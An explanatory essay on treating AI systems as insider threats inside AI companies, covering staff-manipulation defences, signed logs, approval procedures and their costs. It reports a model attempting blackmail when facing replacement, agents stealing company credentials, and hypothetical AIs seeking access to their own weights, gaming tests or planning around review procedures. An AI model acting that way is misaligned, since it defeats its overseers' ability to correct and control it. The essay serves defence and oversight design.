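Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's authority on personnel security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute suggest treating AI systems as possible insiders. In their definition, an insider betrays trust by using legitimate access in potentially harmful ways. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, divide the defenses into three groups:

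- Before trust: organizations check a job applicant's identity, record and references. For an AI system they can test its behavior and examine its training data.
- During trust: they limit and monitor access, investigate warning signs, and dismiss an employee or retire a model.
- Foundations: they make someone accountable, encourage reporting and share information with others.

Employees tend to accumulate access as they change jobs, and Martin and Mercer expect the same of AI systems. An AI system might persuade a systems manager to give it more access by claiming it can't do its job otherwise. They also note that an upgraded model may get less scrutiny than the original did. A company could treat each upgrade as a new hire, so that the old model's permissions lapse and someone has to grant them again.

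The comparison between human insiders and AI systems has limits. A human insider may fear prison, but it is unclear whether anyone can meaningfully hold an AI system accountable. Martin and Mercer admit that there is little evidence on insider risk for either people or AI. They also thought an AI system was unlikely to turn hostile just because it was about to be retired. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in 84% of test scenarios in which it faced replacement. The scenarios were artificial, but the results weaken Martin and Mercer's view.

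### How could a company protect its staff from manipulation?

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, want developers to include manipulation of employees in the safety case for using a model internally. They describe an AI system that earns researchers' trust through useful work, then asks for access to its own weights so that it can look for vulnerabilities. A developer could make any of three arguments that this won't succeed:

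- The model is not capable of manipulating staff.
- It may be capable, but the company's safeguards would stop it.
- It could succeed, but it can be trusted not to try.

The first argument takes a lot of testing. As an example of a suitable standard, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each test task. Meeting that standard would take about 4,600 attempts per task even if the model never succeeded, and realistic tests need human participants.

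For the second argument, they propose monitoring conversations, removing personal details about staff from the model's memory, and having another system ask the model to back up its claims. Software could also paraphrase the model's messages to remove emotional pressure, though this would not remove lies. To test these defenses, a team would train a substitute model to manipulate volunteers. Ethical rules would probably prevent testing blackmail or bribery on people.

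They regard current evidence for the third argument as insufficient, because a model may behave well only when it recognizes a test.

Restricting who can approve a weight copy also helps, because an AI system then has to persuade more people. This protects less if a whole team has slowly come to believe that security rules obstruct its research, so the second reviewer should come from outside the team and ideally not use the same assistant.

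Another proposal is to let only a few designated people talk to a newly trained model, in pairs and for limited periods, at first only by text. They would have no access to weights or other infrastructure, so they could do little if the model persuaded them of something. This would be hard to apply to established models in companies where most staff use AI all day. A more practical version would apply only to reviewers of irreversible decisions, who would read the documents and decide without an AI assistant.

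Under another proposal, if an AI system escaped and might be reading people's messages, the people in charge of the response would meet in rooms built to prevent electronic eavesdropping, so that the system could not learn their plans. This would have suited the investigation of the July intrusion, in which agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. But the people in the room would still need trustworthy reports from outside it.

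### Would AI reviewers and signed logs work better?

The best argument for AI reviewers is the Claude Code experiment, in which a classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. An AI reviewer can also read a long chat thread in seconds and might have found the engineer's unanswered question about the inspection.

An AI reviewer that works only from the company's files can't tell whether those files are true. It can't visit the data center or notice that a colleague is frightened. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check one another, which reduces the risk of shared flaws. An AI developer may not want to send its secrets to a competitor's model, but it could run an openly available one on its own machines. People can investigate any problem the AI reviewer finds, but the two human reviewers should still read the originals even if it finds none.

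Signed logs help detect altered records. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one and is cryptographically signed. If someone changes Monday's entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's. To hide the change, an attacker would have to rewrite and sign every later entry.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend signed records of each version of a model, storage that nobody can overwrite, and regular comparisons between the model in use and the approved version. These measures would help detect secret changes that make a model serve an attacker. They also recommend that several people authorize any new model release, change to the training data, or update to the software that filters it. They acknowledge that many of these measures would slow developers down.

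A signature shows only that whoever signed the entry had the key. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents stole company credentials in July. An agent that stole a signing key could write a false history with valid signatures.

A paper record can help reveal whether someone has altered the log. At the end of each day, someone copies the log's latest fingerprint into the offline notebook. If anyone later rewrites an earlier entry, the fingerprint will no longer match the one in the notebook. One handwritten line can protect thousands of entries this way, but it can't reveal an entry that was false from the start.

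### Where does the comparison with banks, missiles and ballots break down?

A bank clerk can check whether a supplier changed its account, a missile crew can check whether the codes in a message match the card, and an election auditor can check the paper ballots to see who won. A request to copy model weights can be checked in a similar way because it names a model and a destination. Most other decisions about AI are judgments that staff make through many small choices, so they offer nothing as definite to check.

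A training objective depends on which tasks developers include, how they score them and which warnings they dismiss. The flaws Anthropic found in its training environments had built up across many separate tasks. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly describe releasing a model as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They want records of the earlier ones too, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. People at a release meeting may see only the results of those earlier decisions.

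Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while AI agents write more code. Each choice is reasonable, but all of them reduce oversight. If such choices reduced the share of agent activity that monitors cover by 2% each month, coverage would fall to about 62% of its original level after two years, without anyone having asked a second person to approve a 38% cut. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they have not confirmed that this happens in practice.

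To catch this kind of drift, a company has to look at the total. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and the amount of AI-written code per reviewer. Two people could compare these figures with a printed copy of the previous year's and decide whether to accept the change. They would need to check the figures by counting a sample by hand, because an AI system may have compiled them.

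Banks and election offices can consult a record of the right answer, but no such record exists for whether a training objective is wise. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance what they must finish before the next step, such as particular evaluations and reviews of serious incidents. Reviewers would then have something definite to verify. Someone still has to decide what goes on the list, and a short list is easy to complete.

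Finally, the AI system under review may be able to read the company's procedures and plan around them. It may also draft the company's forms and summarize its meetings, which criminals studying a bank's procedures don't usually do. Election officials deal with a similar problem by rolling dice to select ballots for audit only after they have locked the machine records. AI developers can copy this by choosing reviewers and audit samples at random, offline, after staff have submitted their documents.

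## What do these checks cost?

A meeting in a room without phones takes several busy people away from their work, and it may hold up a project that earns money. On average, a check pays for itself when:

q × r × L > staff cost + delay cost

Here q is the chance that a request is corrupt, meaning forged, altered or based on false information. The check catches a share r of corrupt requests, and L is the loss if one gets through.

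Suppose one in 10,000 requests to copy model weights is corrupt, the check would catch half of the corrupt requests, and a stolen model would cost the company $1 billion. Each check then prevents an expected loss of 0.0001 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $50,000. The eight-step procedure for copying the weights costs $6,000 if it takes 40 hours of staff time at $150 an hour.

That leaves $44,000 to cover delay. If the new data center would earn $500,000 a day, about two hours of waiting would use that up. The company should therefore start the checks while technicians are still installing the machines, when waiting costs nothing.

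For the small approvals that AI agents request all day, though, checking costs more than it saves. Suppose staff approve 5,000 agent commands a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and each harmful one costs $1,000 to repair. In the Claude Code experiment, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the approvals save $68 a day. If each takes 30 seconds, they use about 42 hours of staff time a day, which costs $6,250. The saving is probably even smaller, since people's attention falls as requests pile up.

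| Request | q | r | L | Value of one check | Staff cost of one check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy model weights to a new site | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | $1 billion | $50,000 | $6,000 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | $4 million | $2,000 | $150 |
| Run a routine agent command | 1 in 10,000 | 13.6% | $1,000 | 1.4 cents | $1.25 |

Apart from the 13.6%, these figures are illustrative. Nobody outside the AI developers knows how many weight requests are corrupt, and the developers may not know either, so it is easier to start from the cost and calculate the break-even rate. At $6,000 a check, the weight-copy procedure breaks even if one request in 83,000 is corrupt. A company that copies its weights 40 times a year would waste money on the checks only if it expected fewer than one corrupt request in 2,000 years.

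The value of r should count only requests that no other safeguard would stop. When a human tester was added to the Claude Code classifier, the share of dangerous commands stopped rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A check on copying model weights that added so little would be worth $600, a tenth of its staff cost.

Companies are likely to set L too low, because they bear only part of the loss. If thieves used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer much of the harm. The rule also relies on averages, so a company that would go bankrupt from a $1 billion loss should be willing to spend more than $50,000 on the check.

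### Approval boards in the 2010s

Some of the best data on how approvals affect work come from software teams before AI agents. Many companies required a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team, to approve changes to live software. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes the 2018 book *Accelerate*, in which Nicole Forsgren, Gene Kim and Jez Humble analyzed industry reports from 2014 to 2017. Teams that needed outside approval released changes less often, took longer to deliver each one and recovered more slowly from failures, and their changes failed about as often as other teams' did.

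DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, reached a similar conclusion in 2019. Its *Streamlining change approval* explains how slow approval can cause failures. Teams that have to wait save up their changes and release them together, and a large release is riskier than a small one. Members of an approval board may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change and that automated tests look for errors, so that the board can concentrate on coordination and major business decisions. It also warns against putting every change through the same process, because reviewers then have too little time for the risky ones.

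Committees may be slow mainly because their members have to find a time to meet. In a survey by Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing updates, organizations with cross-department committees scored 40% to 60% lower on delivery than those with very complex multi-step approvals.

This research is a poor guide to irreversible decisions. It counted changes that broke something, which a team can often fix by restoring the previous version, and did not measure theft or sabotage. Teams with frequent failures may also have set up boards because of those failures, which would make the boards look less useful than they were. DORA's preferred method is a two-person rule, since someone other than the author has to approve each change.

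It is hard, though, to find a reviewer who both understands a request and is independent of it. A close colleague understands the work but may share the requester's manager, briefing and AI assistant. A reviewer from another department is more independent but needs hours to learn the facts. For a request to copy model weights, a company can use one reviewer of each kind.

Staff who face a slow procedure may also save up their requests, as the software teams did, and ask for one approval to cover ten copies. Limiting each approval to one model and one destination prevents this but requires more meetings.

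### Code that outran its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company where output grew much faster than the number of reviewers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal that within a year each engineer would use AI to complete twice as many pull requests, or proposed code changes.

The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by the end it labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

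Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. Software took over much of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a commented review grew by a factor of about 1.7, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, so the company got a larger number of careful reviews only by having more people do them.

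Waiting times grew too. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first draft to completion before the surge, more than about 114 hours at the peak, and still more than about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass human reviewers.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weak evidence about security, because a change that quietly gives an agent too much access breaks nothing, so nobody has a reason to reverse it. The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and other companies may have seen less strain.

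The company measured success by counting completed pull requests, which didn't reflect the drop in human review. Managers notice when an approval delays a project but may not notice when people stop checking. He and colleagues suggest setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can skip human review.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Security work can take staff time and delay products before anyone makes a request. In April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had by early summer.

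Anthropic did not publish the cost. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year and the reassignment lasted three months, the engineers' time alone cost about $19 million. Spending that much to avoid a $1 billion loss would pay off if it cut the chance of the loss by about two percentage points. The cut would have to be larger to cover the cost of the paused features as well. Most of the results Anthropic lists are technical, such as blocking outbound traffic. Printed directories, handheld devices and a safe would cost far less.

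Human review also limited how fast Anthropic could resume work after the summer's security incidents. The company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some still needed human review at the end of August.

### Emergencies, travel and competitors

One unreachable approver can block urgent work, just as one lost key made an election impossible to count. If each approver is out of reach 10% of the time, a request that needs both of two named people will get stuck 19% of the time. If any two of four people can approve it, that falls to about 0.4%.

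A longer list of approvers gives a thief more accounts to attack. A company with four approvers can avoid much of this risk by putting two on duty at a time and accepting approvals only from them.

DORA advises making the normal process fast enough to use in an emergency. A separate emergency route would attract criminals, who already claim urgency to talk clerks out of callbacks. Many emergency actions stop something, which one person can do alone. Copying a model's weights is rarely urgent, so it doesn't need a shortcut.

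In-person confirmation costs more when staff work from home or in different cities. If two reviewers each lose a day of work worth $1,200 and spend $800 on travel, the meeting costs an extra $4,000. That is reasonable when the check is worth $50,000 to the company, but not when it is worth $2,000. The company could appoint approvers at each main office or schedule decisions for days when the reviewers are already together.

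A company that delays a release for a week of checks may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Anthropic distinguishes a company putting safety ahead of speed on its own from an industry agreeing on ways to avoid a race to the bottom. It wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating its pace as soon as possible, and some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed a letter calling for more coordination. If every developer had to spend the same week on checks, none would lose ground to the others.

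Competition is a weaker reason to skip checks on copies of model weights, because the company can do the checks while it prepares the new site. Skipping them could also let someone steal the model, and a rival might end up with it.

### Talking off the record

A meeting without phones or laptops keeps intruders and AI systems out, but it also leaves investigators with few records. Unrecorded communication can be expensive, as financial firms have learned. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) require the firms they oversee to keep records of business communications, but many employees used text messages or WhatsApp on their own phones instead of the recorded channels.

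The SEC (2026) counts 95 cases and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022 for failing to keep such messages. The CFTC (2024) had imposed another $1.124 billion on 22 institutions by that year. JPMorgan Chase, Citi and several other large banks paid $200 million each, according to Banking Dive.

The SEC's current leadership regards these cases as a misuse of resources, because the agency identified no direct harm to investors in them. The Investment Company Institute's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) calls the penalties on asset managers "vastly disproportionate". The institute represents fund companies, which have an interest in lighter rules. In July 2026 the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its October agenda, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). One would clarify or remove the test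 for which of a broker's messages the firm must keep.

The lack of identified harm is weak evidence that there was none, because investigators would have looked for it in the missing messages. When the SEC fined 26 firms a total of $390 million in August 2024, it argued that unarchived messages hinder investigations, CFO Dive reports. But a missing message doesn't prove misconduct, and many of these employees may have texted because it was convenient.

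These rules apply to financial firms, and the fines were for electronic messages, so an AI developer can generally hold an unrecorded meeting. Moving a sensitive discussion to an app that deletes messages would be riskier, especially if the company expects a lawsuit or investigation, because US law then requires it to preserve relevant evidence.

### Who watches a closed room?

Secrecy protects a dishonest group as well as an honest one. Suppose four executives learn that a model has failed a safety test. They meet without devices, agree to release it anyway, and tell the staff that the review went well. Two authorized people sign, so the release satisfies the two-person rule. If the executives had used email, an engineer might have seen the thread or an investigator might have read it later. A few leaders could also use such a meeting to agree on secret instructions that make a model serve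 their own interests.

Supervisors inside the group may not prevent this. In the messaging cases, the SEC found violations among supervisors and senior managers, and the CFTC found that some of the people responsible for enforcing the rules had broken them. So someone outside the group needs to hold a record of what happened.

One remedy is to keep paper minutes that list who attended, which documents they read, what they decided and who objected. Everyone signs two copies, and one goes to someone the group can't dismiss, such as an independent board member. If the group is investigating an AI system that may be reading the company's files, it can seal the minutes in a numbered envelope and set a date for opening it. The company's ordinary records would then show only that a meeting took place, who attended and the envelope's number.

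Minutes can still be false if everyone in the room agrees to lie. An outside witness, like the volunteers at ICANN's key ceremonies, makes that harder. A witness to the copying of model weights would only need to confirm that the reviewers had the original documents and decided separately, not to understand the model.

The group could hold its real discussion earlier, without the witness. To stop the group from acting without the witness, the company could give the witness a handheld device like the reviewers' and make the network equipment require all three codes before allowing a copy. The witness could then block an improper copy, but would be one more person who has to travel, keep secrets and answer the phone.
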